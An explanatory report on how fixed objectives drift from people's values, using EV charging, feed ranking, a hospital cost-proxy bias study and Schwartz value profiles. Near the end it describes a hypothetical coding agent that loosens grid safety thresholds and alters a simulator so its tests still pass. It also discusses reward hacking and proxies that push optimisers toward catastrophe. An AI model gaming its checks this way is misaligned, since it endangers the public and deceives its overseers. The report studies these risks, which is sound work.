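# Modelling individual users' ethical preferences to correct value misalignment in automated decisions

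## The problem and the proposed correction

An automated decision is a choice that software makes with little or no human involvement at the time. Such software now orders social media feeds, flags possible benefit fraud, trades shares and steers cars, working towards goals that its builders set in advance. The people affected by its decisions may want something else. One proposed remedy is to build a model of what each user thinks is right and use that model to change what the system does.

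Car charging is a simple example. Suppose a driver plugs in her electric car in the evening and will not need it until late the next afternoon. Charging takes four hours, and the charger's software is programmed only to choose the four cheapest. Her tariff is lowest at night, so the car charges then. But coal and gas plants supply most of the night-time power on her grid, and she bought the car to cut her emissions. She would happily have paid a little more to charge at noon, on solar power. The charger worked correctly and kept her bill as low as possible, but she would not have chosen this outcome.

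How often this happens depends on the grid. *A Multi-Criterion Approach to Smart EV Charging* (2025) warns that charging based only on price may shift demand to hours when power is cheap but not clean. Home batteries raise the same worry. In 2018, Babacan, Abdulla and colleagues modelled households across 16 large US utility territories in *Unintended Effects of Residential Energy Storage on Emissions*. According to E&E News' *Batteries could worsen CO2 emissions*, people trying to save money draw from the grid when power is cheapest, which in many places meant using coal power. Grids have changed since then, and charging for lowest cost can also reduce emissions. *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (2025) reports that this tends to happen wherever plentiful renewable power lowers prices, although charging for lowest emissions could in theory reduce them further. The driver's complaint is therefore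 serious on some grids and minor on others, and a designer who tests the software on a sunny, windy grid might never notice the problem.

This charger's fixed objective is cost. A fixed objective is the quantity that a designer has built a system to maximise or minimise, and that the people it affects cannot revise. An objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people value that is harder to measure. A meter records price and a server log records clicks, but no similar record shows whether this driver's car was charged in a good way or whether a news feed was worth reading. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that designers build many objectives ad hoc around what is easy to measure, and that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task behind it.

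Value misalignment is the gap between what a system's choices promote and what the people they affect value. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on machines with objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". There is also a proof that incomplete objectives can cause harm.

### Operator, user and everyone else

Russell's "our own" does not distinguish between people, but the same system can suit one person and fail another. LaCroix argues that misalignment is always relative to a particular party, so the claim that a system "is aligned" is incomplete unless it specifies with whom. The company that runs the charging network, for example, may be content with a charger that minimises cost.

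It helps to distinguish three parties: the operator, who sets the objective; the user, whose values the system models (here, the driver); and other people whom the decision affects, such as those who live downwind of the coal plant. LaCroix instead groups developers, companies and end users as "shareholders" and contrasts them with the "stakeholders" who live with the consequences. That works for his argument about governance, but it puts the driver and the charging company in the same group, and the case for modelling her values depends on their wanting different things.

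*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) comes closer to what is needed. It treats developers, users and society as separate parties and lists the ways a system can favour one at another's expense. A developer can gain at the user's expense, for instance by manipulating people into serving its goals. A user can gain at society's expense by pushing burdens onto others. Society can gain at the user's expense when a collective goal limits personal freedom too much.

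An accurate model of the driver's values helps where the operator has been gaining at her expense. It helps the people downwind only if she cares about them. If she cares only about her bill, following her values more closely could leave them worse off.

### From a person's answers to a changed decision

Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe the correction in *Ethical Alignment in Citizen-Centric AI* as a layer on top of an existing system. For a single user, this layer elicits her preferences, builds a model of them, uses the model to change the system's decisions, and updates the model as her preferences change.

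Elicitation means getting information about someone's preferences. Deshmukh and colleagues list several methods, including questionnaires, games, watching what people do, and conversation with a language model that follows up on the reasons behind a choice. All of them have flaws. People who are asked directly may give the answer they think they should give instead of the one they believe. Watching behaviour avoids that problem, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that people click on plenty of things that neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

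The aim is to model a person's ethical preferences, meaning how they rank options on moral grounds rather than by taste or convenience. The driver's wish to have less coal burned on her behalf would be an ethical preference, while wanting the cabin warm at five o'clock would be a matter of convenience. The term is not quite settled. Deshmukh and colleagues use it for a preference among whole moral theories. One household might want an energy manager that does the most good for the entire building, another might want one that shows the virtue of being eco-friendly and uses renewable power first, and a third might want one that follows set rules.

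*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives each user of a public robot an "ethical profile" that ranks considerations from 1 to 5 in a given context. An imaginary user called Alice gives 5 to helping people with health conditions first, 4 to people with a small child and 2 to elderly people. This is one form of value profile, a stored description of how much a person cares about each value on a list. The numbers are value weights, and they matter when values conflict.

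To change a decision, the system also needs a rule that says how far each option serves each value in the setting at hand. The name for this rule is grounding. A common way to combine the two is to multiply and add:

score of an option = sum over all values of (weight of the value × how far the option serves it)

With made-up numbers for the charger, night charging scores 1.0 on thrift and 0.2 on the environment, while noon charging scores 0.6 on thrift and 0.9 on the environment. A driver who weights the environment at 0.7 and thrift at 0.3 gets a weighted score of 0.44 for night and 0.81 for noon, so her car charges at noon. Her neighbour, who weights the environment at 0.2 and thrift at 0.8, gets 0.84 for night and 0.66 for noon, so his car charges at night. The decision switches at a weight of about 0.36 on the environment. The closer a driver's true weight is to that point, the smaller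 the error in the elicited weight needed to change the decision.

The grounding can be wrong even when the weights are right. An EV charger could accurately model how much its driver cares about clean charging and still choose the wrong hours because it models the grid incorrectly. *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* found that moving charging to the hours with the lowest short-run marginal emissions, meaning the extra emissions from one more unit of demand on the existing grid, may not bring the expected emissions savings in the long term.

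Updating is the last step in the loop and is easy to neglect. Deshmukh and colleagues imagine a road user who cares mostly about speed until an accident makes him cautious. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which suits a user like this better than a one-off questionnaire does.

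Even if the loop works and the profile is accurate, it does not follow that the system should act on the profile. One can test the profile's accuracy against the user's later choices or her own verdict, but whether her values should govern a particular decision is a moral and political question that accuracy cannot settle.

### Decisions for one person and decisions for several

Some automated decisions are individual, meaning the outcome can differ from person to person. The driver's home charger makes this kind of decision, since her car can charge at noon while her neighbour's charges at night. The order of posts in a feed is another example. A shared decision has one outcome for several people, such as who receives a donated kidney. Deshmukh and colleagues give an example with the same car, now self-driving and carrying several people. Some want the expensive charger that runs on green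 energy and others want the cheap one that does not, but the car can stop at only one. Somebody then has to choose a method of aggregation, which is a way to combine several people's preferences into one choice.

Reichert and colleagues' robot also faces a shared decision. It is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when an elderly man called Bob asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Each request's score is the sum of the ranks that apply to it. Under Alice's profile, her request scores 7 (4 for the child and 3 for urgency) and Bob's scores 2 for his age. Under Bob's profile, her request scores 8 and his scores 4. Even Bob's profile favours Alice's request, which makes this an easy shared decision, and the robot continues guiding her. When the profiles do not agree, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

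*The Challenge of Value Alignment* observes that most technical discussion has concentrated on one person and one machine, which is also where the proposal looks most attractive. But a decision made for one person can still affect others. For example, the driver and her neighbour can have different charging schedules, and both schedules will cause emissions.

### A list of values to weigh

A profile needs a list of values to score, and one of the most widely used lists comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In 1992 he proposed ten basic values, which he defined as goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same range of values into 19. These include universalism–nature (preservation of the natural environment), self-direction–action (the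 freedom to determine one's own actions) and conformity–rules (compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations).

The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because an action that serves one gets in the way of the other. Self-direction–action and conformity–rules conflict in this way, since a person who always follows the rules has less freedom to decide for herself what to do. If the grid company asks everyone to delay charging on a cold evening, a charger that complies automatically suits a driver who gives great weight to rules and irritates one who wants to make up her own mind. Many people care about both values, so a designer needs to know which one they put first when the two conflict.

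Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. They could distinguish all 19 statistically, and the order around the circle largely matched their predictions. About two thirds of the participants were university students, and all the samples were convenience samples, so the study is better evidence of how values relate to one another than of how common each one is. The researchers also caution that the position of universalism–nature, the value our driver cares about, is uncertain, and that values opposite each other on the circle do not necessarily conflict most strongly. It would therefore be a mistake to use the diagram to measure conflicts between values.

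The list also fits poorly with the idea of an ethical preference, because it includes hedonism and power through control of material resources, which few people would call moral grounds for anything. A Schwartz profile therefore describes what someone cares about in general, and her ethics is only part of that. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, also object that many of the terms are not purely descriptive, because people tend to assume that benevolence is good and its absence bad, whatever they would actually do. Donati and colleagues prefer to describe concrete situations and record what a person would do in each.

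### What the law leaves open

The answers to some moral questions should not depend on the user's profile, and researchers who build such profiles often mark the boundary with a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) defines hard ethics as moral reasoning insofar as it helps to make, shape or change the law that binds everyone. Hard ethics can therefore go against existing law. Floridi's example is Rosa Parks, who broke the law when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics covers the same moral ground but takes the law as given and considers what one ought to do over and above it, so whatever it recommends is legal. Floridi adds that the two are often hard to separate in practice.

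In the charger example, the law limits power station emissions, and within those limits the driver can choose to charge when electricity is clean or when it is cheap. If she thinks the limits are too lax, her objection is a matter of hard ethics, and she would be wrong to pursue it through her charger's settings.

Engineering papers use the distinction somewhat differently. Reichert and colleagues use "hard ethics" for laws and regulations and "soft ethics" for the user's preferences, which their robot follows unless doing so would break the law. Donati and colleagues explicitly widen "soft ethics" to include a person's freedom to act on her own priorities within what the law and hard ethics permit. Floridi's soft ethics is about what people and companies *ought* to do, and one can be wrong about that. A legal preference may still be a bad one. Treating everything the law allows as a matter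 of personal choice therefore needs a separate argument, though the wider usage makes it tempting.

Donati and colleagues' software would serve people with opposed values equally well. They accept this as a burden, much as one can value a free press whatever it prints. They also recognise that the arrangement depends heavily on good laws, because the stricter the law, the less room it leaves for the user's profile. Floridi had already argued that it would be a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments disregard human rights.

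### Where the idea came from

The ambition came from machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways. Wallach and Allen's 2009 book, which McKinlay and colleagues count among the earliest reviews, distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, which roughly means programming moral rules, having a machine learn them, or combining the two. Much of this work looked for one ethics for all machines. The best-known experiment, the Moral Machine of Awad and colleagues (2018), asked people to choose between two courses for a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash, to find out what society at large expects. Donati and colleagues also present people with scenarios, but to learn what an individual prefers, and mostly in smaller decisions, such as whether to switch off an ad-blocker for an independent newspaper, turn down the thermostat, or buy the ethically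 sourced product over the cheaper one.

Methods for finding those answers came from preference elicitation, which draws on decision theory. Donati and colleagues compare their own view with a behaviourist one, on which a person prefers one thing to another if she chooses it whenever she can. The behaviourist view makes preferences observable, but it also counts choices made out of habit or haste as evidence of what someone wants.

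The problem takes its name from research on value alignment. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers began publishing in earnest around 2015, with definitions that were diverse and often shallow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) had shown why definitions matter by distinguishing the things a system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can all differ for the same person on the same evening. The driver may tap "charge now" out of habit, her past bills may show that she has always chosen the cheap rate, and on reflection she may favour noon. A designer who wants to align the charger with her still has to decide which of these to model.

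## How a fixed objective departs from what people value

Leaving something out of an objective does harm when a system can raise its score at the expense of whatever the designer left out. The driver loses nothing when the charger's software leaves out her taste in music, because charging her car does not affect what she can listen to. Leaving out coal did matter, because on her grid the charger could save her money only by using dirtier power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this problem and worked out when the harm is certain.

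### What happens to the values left out

In one model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and its utility, U(s), is how good that state is for her. She cannot change the world herself, so she gives a machine a proxy for U to maximise. The proxy covers only J of the attributes (J < L), because people cannot list everything they care about and some of it is too hard to measure.

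Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b_i. The machine moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 concerns where this process ends. Take any continuous proxy that strictly increases in each of its J attributes. If the world settles at some state s\*, then every attribute k that the proxy leaves out ends at its floor:

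s\*_k = b_k for every omitted attribute k

Once the machine has maximized its proxy score, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be a perfectly comfortable place. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "u-costly" if maximising the proxy is certain to bring true utility down to u or lower. The theorem then links two statements, each of which implies the other:

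1. For every u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

Compact here means closed and bounded. The possible states that are at least as good as u do not extend to infinity, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The other condition is that the floor is low enough (b_k < B) that things get bad before the omitted attribute stops falling. When both conditions hold, then for any level of utility, however low, some floor is low enough for the machine to bring the person's utility down to that level. This is true whichever attributes she put in the proxy and however the machine searches.

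An example shows why compactness matters. Suppose someone values two goods equally, the machine can always swap one unit of the second for one unit of the first, and the proxy counts only the first. The machine could keep swapping until she has 1,000 of the first and minus 990 of the second, but her total would still be 10, so the omission would leave her no worse off. Real trade-offs are rarely this harmless, because people usually get less from each extra unit of something they already have in plenty, and each extra unit often takes more resources to produce.

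### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed whose designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

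Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the feed starts in chronological order, with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.68 | 6.68 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 13.36 | 18 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

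A designer who watches only the proxy sees it improve throughout, from 6 to 14.14. True utility also rises at first, but then it falls, slowly to begin with. Over the last 0.78 points of proxy improvement, true utility falls by 3.86 points, which is more than it had gained up to then. A trial that stopped at the second row would have shown the proxy working well.

Whether users end up worse off depends on the floors. If a rule kept diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the feed would end at about (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a true utility of 19.66. Users would be better off than when they started, even though the proxy would still omit those two attributes. The floors also prevent the example from showing the unlimited harm of Theorem 2. With floors at 0, the worst result is 14.14. Floors below 0 would not solve this, because a sum of squares treats −3 as using as much attention as 3, whereas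 the theorem requires a constraint that always rises with each attribute. The example does show how the same proxy can first help users and then harm them, but only experiments on real engagement-ranked feeds can show how far any platform has moved from help to harm.

### When to change the objective

The designer could have known when to stop by asking how much good each attribute does for the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this an attribute's sensitivity:

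sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

In the feed, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to utility and uses 2s_i of the budget, so the sensitivity is 1/(2s_i). At the start this is 1/6, or about 0.17, for revenue and engagement quality, and 1/12, or about 0.08, for diversity and well-being, so the designer had picked the right two attributes. When all four reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and no trade between them can raise utility. If the feed continues to (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the order reverses, to about 0.08 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.13 for the other two. The designer should have changed the objective at 5, in this case by stopping. If she noticed only at 6, the right proxy would have been diversity and well-being, the two attributes she had left out.

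So the objective was a good one when she chose it and became a bad one later, although nobody's values had changed.

Theorem 3 turns this into a guarantee, but it needs an extra assumption about the machine. An inefficient machine might destroy diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the safest course would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes from the omitted attributes only the resources it uses to raise the proxy. They also assume that U is concave and C is convex, which rules out increasing returns. If the proxy consists of the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities and treats the others as fixed at their current levels, then any efficient increase in the proxy within some neighbourhood of the current state also increases true utility.

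The neighbourhood in which the proxy raises true utility may be small, so under Proposition 4 the person revises the proxy at fixed intervals. Each time, the person checks the state of the world and gives the machine a new proxy based on the J attributes that are now most sensitive. True utility rises at every step if the machine moves slowly enough to stay inside the neighbourhood until the next revision. A machine that changes the world twice as fast needs revisions twice as often. The guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

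Another way to protect the omitted attributes is to forbid the machine to change them. With diversity and well-being held at 6, revenue and engagement quality could each rise to 3.74, for a true utility of 19.48, which is far better than 14.14 and close to the maximum of 20. But a designer who cannot list everything people care about will also struggle to tell a machine to leave it all alone.

Updating has a similar weakness. In the model, the person sees the whole state of the world at each revision, including the attributes missing from the proxy. But the feed's designer left out well-being because she could not measure it. She would have to learn about its decline from sources such as complaints, surveys or users leaving, possibly late.

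### A value profile is also incomplete

These results apply to the proposed correction as well as to the systems it would correct, because no value profile covers everything its owner cares about. The driver's profile listed only thrift and the environment, and neither value favours keeping some charge in the car for an emergency. A system that optimises strongly for those two values could reduce anything that trades off against them, just as the feed reduced diversity.

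Deshmukh and colleagues' road user needed a new profile because an accident had changed his mind. The feed example shows that a profile can also need revision when its owner's mind has not changed, which strengthens the case for updating profiles. Suppose the driver's charger follows her profile for a year and her bills double. She cares about money and clean air exactly as she did before, but the next pound now matters more to her. A profile with constant weights cannot reflect this, so somebody has to ask her again.

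Adding more values to the list would not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) respond to an objection that the earlier model considers only proxies that omit something. Their proxies include every attribute the person cares about and reward more of each, but may weight the attributes differently than she does. Suppose there is a possible state in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another, and she values that state at some low level η or less. Then some proxy of this kind leads a powerful optimiser to an outcome no better than η for her. The theorem assumes that the range of possible states is bounded.

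Their example is a restaurant whose managers want an AI system to optimise for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The managers give the system accurate data on both. If the trade-off between them is wrong, the system buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

Larger errors in the weights do more damage. In the feed, the true weights on the four attributes are 0.25 each. A system with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 would produce a true utility of 19.61, which is hardly a loss. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 would produce 17.15, which is worse than the chronological feed the system replaced, even though its objective includes all four attributes. A roughly accurate profile can therefore be good enough, at least where trade-offs are as smooth as these.

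It is harder to be confident that a profile is roughly accurate for the options that matter. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings exactly as its operators do, but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A strong optimiser would therefore choose the crash. The example is contrived, and the researchers stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Still, it is a good reason to test a profile on the options a system would choose when using it, not just on a random sample of questions.

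Small errors can also grow when a system acts repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy reward that is correct except at one intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it gets the highest average proxy reward by never leaving the intermediate state. Thrift in the driver's profile may play the same role, since most people save money for the sake of something else.

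### More capable systems

The theorems so far describe a system that has fully optimised its objective. Most systems never get close, and a weak optimiser with a poor objective may do little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy examine what changes as systems become more capable. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. The charger's cost objective is consequentialist, and so is a value profile that scores each option by its results. Training a system to imitate people is different because it scores the actions themselves.

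Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can usually fix the loophole. But they worry about what a very capable system would find in a complicated environment. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. Because the danger comes from competence, they set a safety threshold somewhere between these two cases and count any outcome below it as catastrophic.

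They then ask how much a designer would have to tell the system to keep it above that threshold. Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d_KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

The left side is the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true objective r\*. On the right, p measures how reliably a capable system could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The other factor grows as the safety threshold V† rises above what a system would achieve with a random goal, where V̄ is the average result and σ̄ is its standard deviation. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and d_KL is a standard measure of how different two such coins are. The right side is divided by p because the designer needs to describe a long list of safe outcomes, since any one of them may turn out to be impossible.

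The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a random-goal value of 0.01 and p of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a software agent by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

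The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the system cannot learn about the value of one outcome from the value of another. But human values are correlated. A driver who dislikes coal power at midnight will dislike it at one in the morning, and a value profile is useful only because of such regularities. A second theorem allows the system to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, and the case for catastrophe depends on its results.

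In one example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every such trick in advance.

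A home charger cannot do anything like this. It chooses among a few hours in the day and has no access to the meter's software, so even a bad profile has limited consequences. The same profile would be much more dangerous in an agent that could sign contracts or rewrite code on the driver's behalf. This fits what Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than an uninformed system, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. They also suggest updating the objective continually as the system acts, but they do not prove that this would avert catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do give a guarantee for updating, but they assume that the machine is efficient and moves slowly, and that the person can see everything that matters.

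Another option is to avoid combining everything into one score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark. In their example, a self-driving car that learns by imitating people could improve its average score by predicting more precisely where drivers position themselves on wide roads, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. With separate pass marks, good routine driving cannot make up for failing the hazard test. The rule that kept the feed's diversity and well-being at 4 or above worked in much the same way.

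Somebody still has to think of the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest keeping some of them out of training and testing whether the system meets those too. Under their simplest method, about 3,500 held-out requirements are enough to estimate the gap between how well the system meets the two sets to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. That number may be practical for a car company, but it is far more than anyone would supply about their own values.

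### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Researchers were able to measure how far a proxy went wrong when hospitals in the United States used it. Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

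The programme was for people with great health needs, but the software predicted their medical costs. It predicted these well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. However, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, and to discrimination and mistrust within it, as likely reasons. Because of this cost gap, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

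The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off for the programme by replacing healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More accurate predictions of cost would not have closed this gap, because the costs reflected unequal care. The researchers instead trained new predictors with different targets, again without data on race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Relying on doctors to correct the scores helped much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

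The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the bias. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Government Technology reported that two New York State officials wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the product, Impact Pro, on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

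The 84% figure refers to a statistical gap, and the study did not test whether closing it made patients healthier. But the study does show that most of the gap came from the choice of target and could be closed without asking patients about their values. The programme aimed to help the people who needed it most, but the software measured need badly. Building separate value profiles for 3.7 million patients would have been expensive and would not have fixed that problem. Where the people affected broadly agree on what a system is for, the designer should first try to measure that goal better.

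### When people want different things

Better measurement cannot help when people want different things. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, criticise the common assumption that each application has one controlling value for designers to discover. Even if such a value existed, they add, stakeholders might not all agree on it.

Suppose two people use the same phone assistant. Ana gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and convenience 0.1, and Ben does the reverse. The assistant can keep all data on the phone, which scores 10 for privacy and 0 for convenience, or share data with other services, which scores 0 for privacy and 10 for convenience. The designer has measured everything perfectly and left nothing out.

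If the assistant keeps everyone's data on the phone, Ana's weighted score is 9 and Ben's is 1. If it shares everyone's data, the scores are reversed. Averaging their weights does not help, because a weight of 0.5 on each value gives both options a score of 5 and so no reason to choose either. But if the assistant decides separately for each of them, Ana gets privacy, Ben gets convenience, and both score 9. Compared with keeping everyone's data on the phone, Ben gains 8 points and Ana loses nothing, so this is better whether or not her points can be compared with his.

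This is the strongest case for personal modelling, and the benefit would be smaller under other assumptions. If Ana's and Ben's weights were closer, at 0.6 and 0.4 in opposite orders, a single rule would give them scores of 6 and 4, while separate decisions would give them 6 each. A design that scored 9 on both privacy and convenience would give each of them 9 without any profiles. If the assistant mistook Ben for someone like Ana, his score would fall back to 1. If they shared one device, the decision would also be shared, and the designer would again need a single rule.

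Personal weights also depend on data that accurately reflect the values being weighted. A feed that keeps no record of well-being cannot serve a user who gives well-being a weight of 0.9, and the hospital software, which used only cost data, could not have served a patient who cared most about her health.

Osoba and colleagues also warn that parts which are well aligned on their own may not make a well-aligned system. In one child welfare service, caseworkers overrode a new and more accurate risk model more often than was justified. Home charging could also fail as a system if thousands of drivers want clean power and their chargers all move to noon. Demand may then exceed the solar supply, and gas plants will have to make up the difference. None of the owners would get the clean power they wanted, even though each charger followed its owner's profile correctly.

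## Learning one person's ethical preferences from questions and choices

The examples so far have taken the driver's weights, 0.7 for the environment and 0.3 for thrift, as given. Few people could state such numbers about themselves, so a designer has to infer them from what the driver says or does. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different weights for the same person.

### Letting people set their own weights

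The most direct way to learn a user's ethical preferences is a settings page with a slider for each value. Reichert and colleagues' robot uses ranks from 1 to 5 in much the same way. The user can see and change her settings at any time, and nobody has to infer anything about her.

But a slider position is hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital asks someone how much the years of life gained from a kidney transplant should count compared with the years a patient has waited for one, and she answers "twice as much". She might mean that each year gained counts twice as much as each year of waiting. Or she might mean that the difference between the smallest and largest gains among patients counts twice as much as the difference between the shortest and longest waits. If patients gain between 5 and 25 years and wait between 1 and 5, the weight of a year gained relative to a year of waiting is five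 times as large on the first reading as on the second.

Many researchers therefore ask for something easier. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes reporting utilities directly as typically too much to ask of people. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) leaves direct methods out of its review because people find it difficult to supply the information these methods require.

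In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence about kidney allocation. Participants made 60 choices between hypothetical patients in each session, and those who finished all five sessions then scored and ranked the importance of each patient feature. These self-reports did not always match the weights the researchers inferred from the choices. A mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, since both direct answers and choices can mislead.

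### Scoring the Portrait Values Questionnaire

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the 19 Schwartz values indirectly, using 57 one-sentence descriptions of other people, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". The respondent rates how similar this person is to her, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain that the questionnaire never mentions values because people may not have put their own into words. Four of the six labels express some similarity and only two express dissimilarity, because people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important. Most people finish in 4 to 8 minutes, according to *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with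 Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021).

Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three ratings for each value, then subtracts the person's average rating across all 57 items:

centred score = average of the value's three ratings − average of all 57 ratings

The second step, centring, is there because some people give high ratings to everything. Here are three invented respondents:

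| | Three nature ratings | Nature average | Average of all 57 | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5, 6, 5 | 5.33 | 4.60 | +0.73 |
| Neighbour | 5, 6, 5 | 5.33 | 5.50 | −0.17 |
| Driver's brother | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 3.20 | +0.80 |

The driver and her neighbour gave identical answers about nature. But nature stands out among her values, while he rates most other things even higher. Her brother seems to care about nature slightly more than she does, although he gave it lower ratings.

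The brother's score illustrates why centring is controversial. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that someone who rates every value low may simply be less guided by values than other people are. They argue that the average rating can carry real information, which centring removes. If they are right, the brother may care less than his sister about nature and about everything else.

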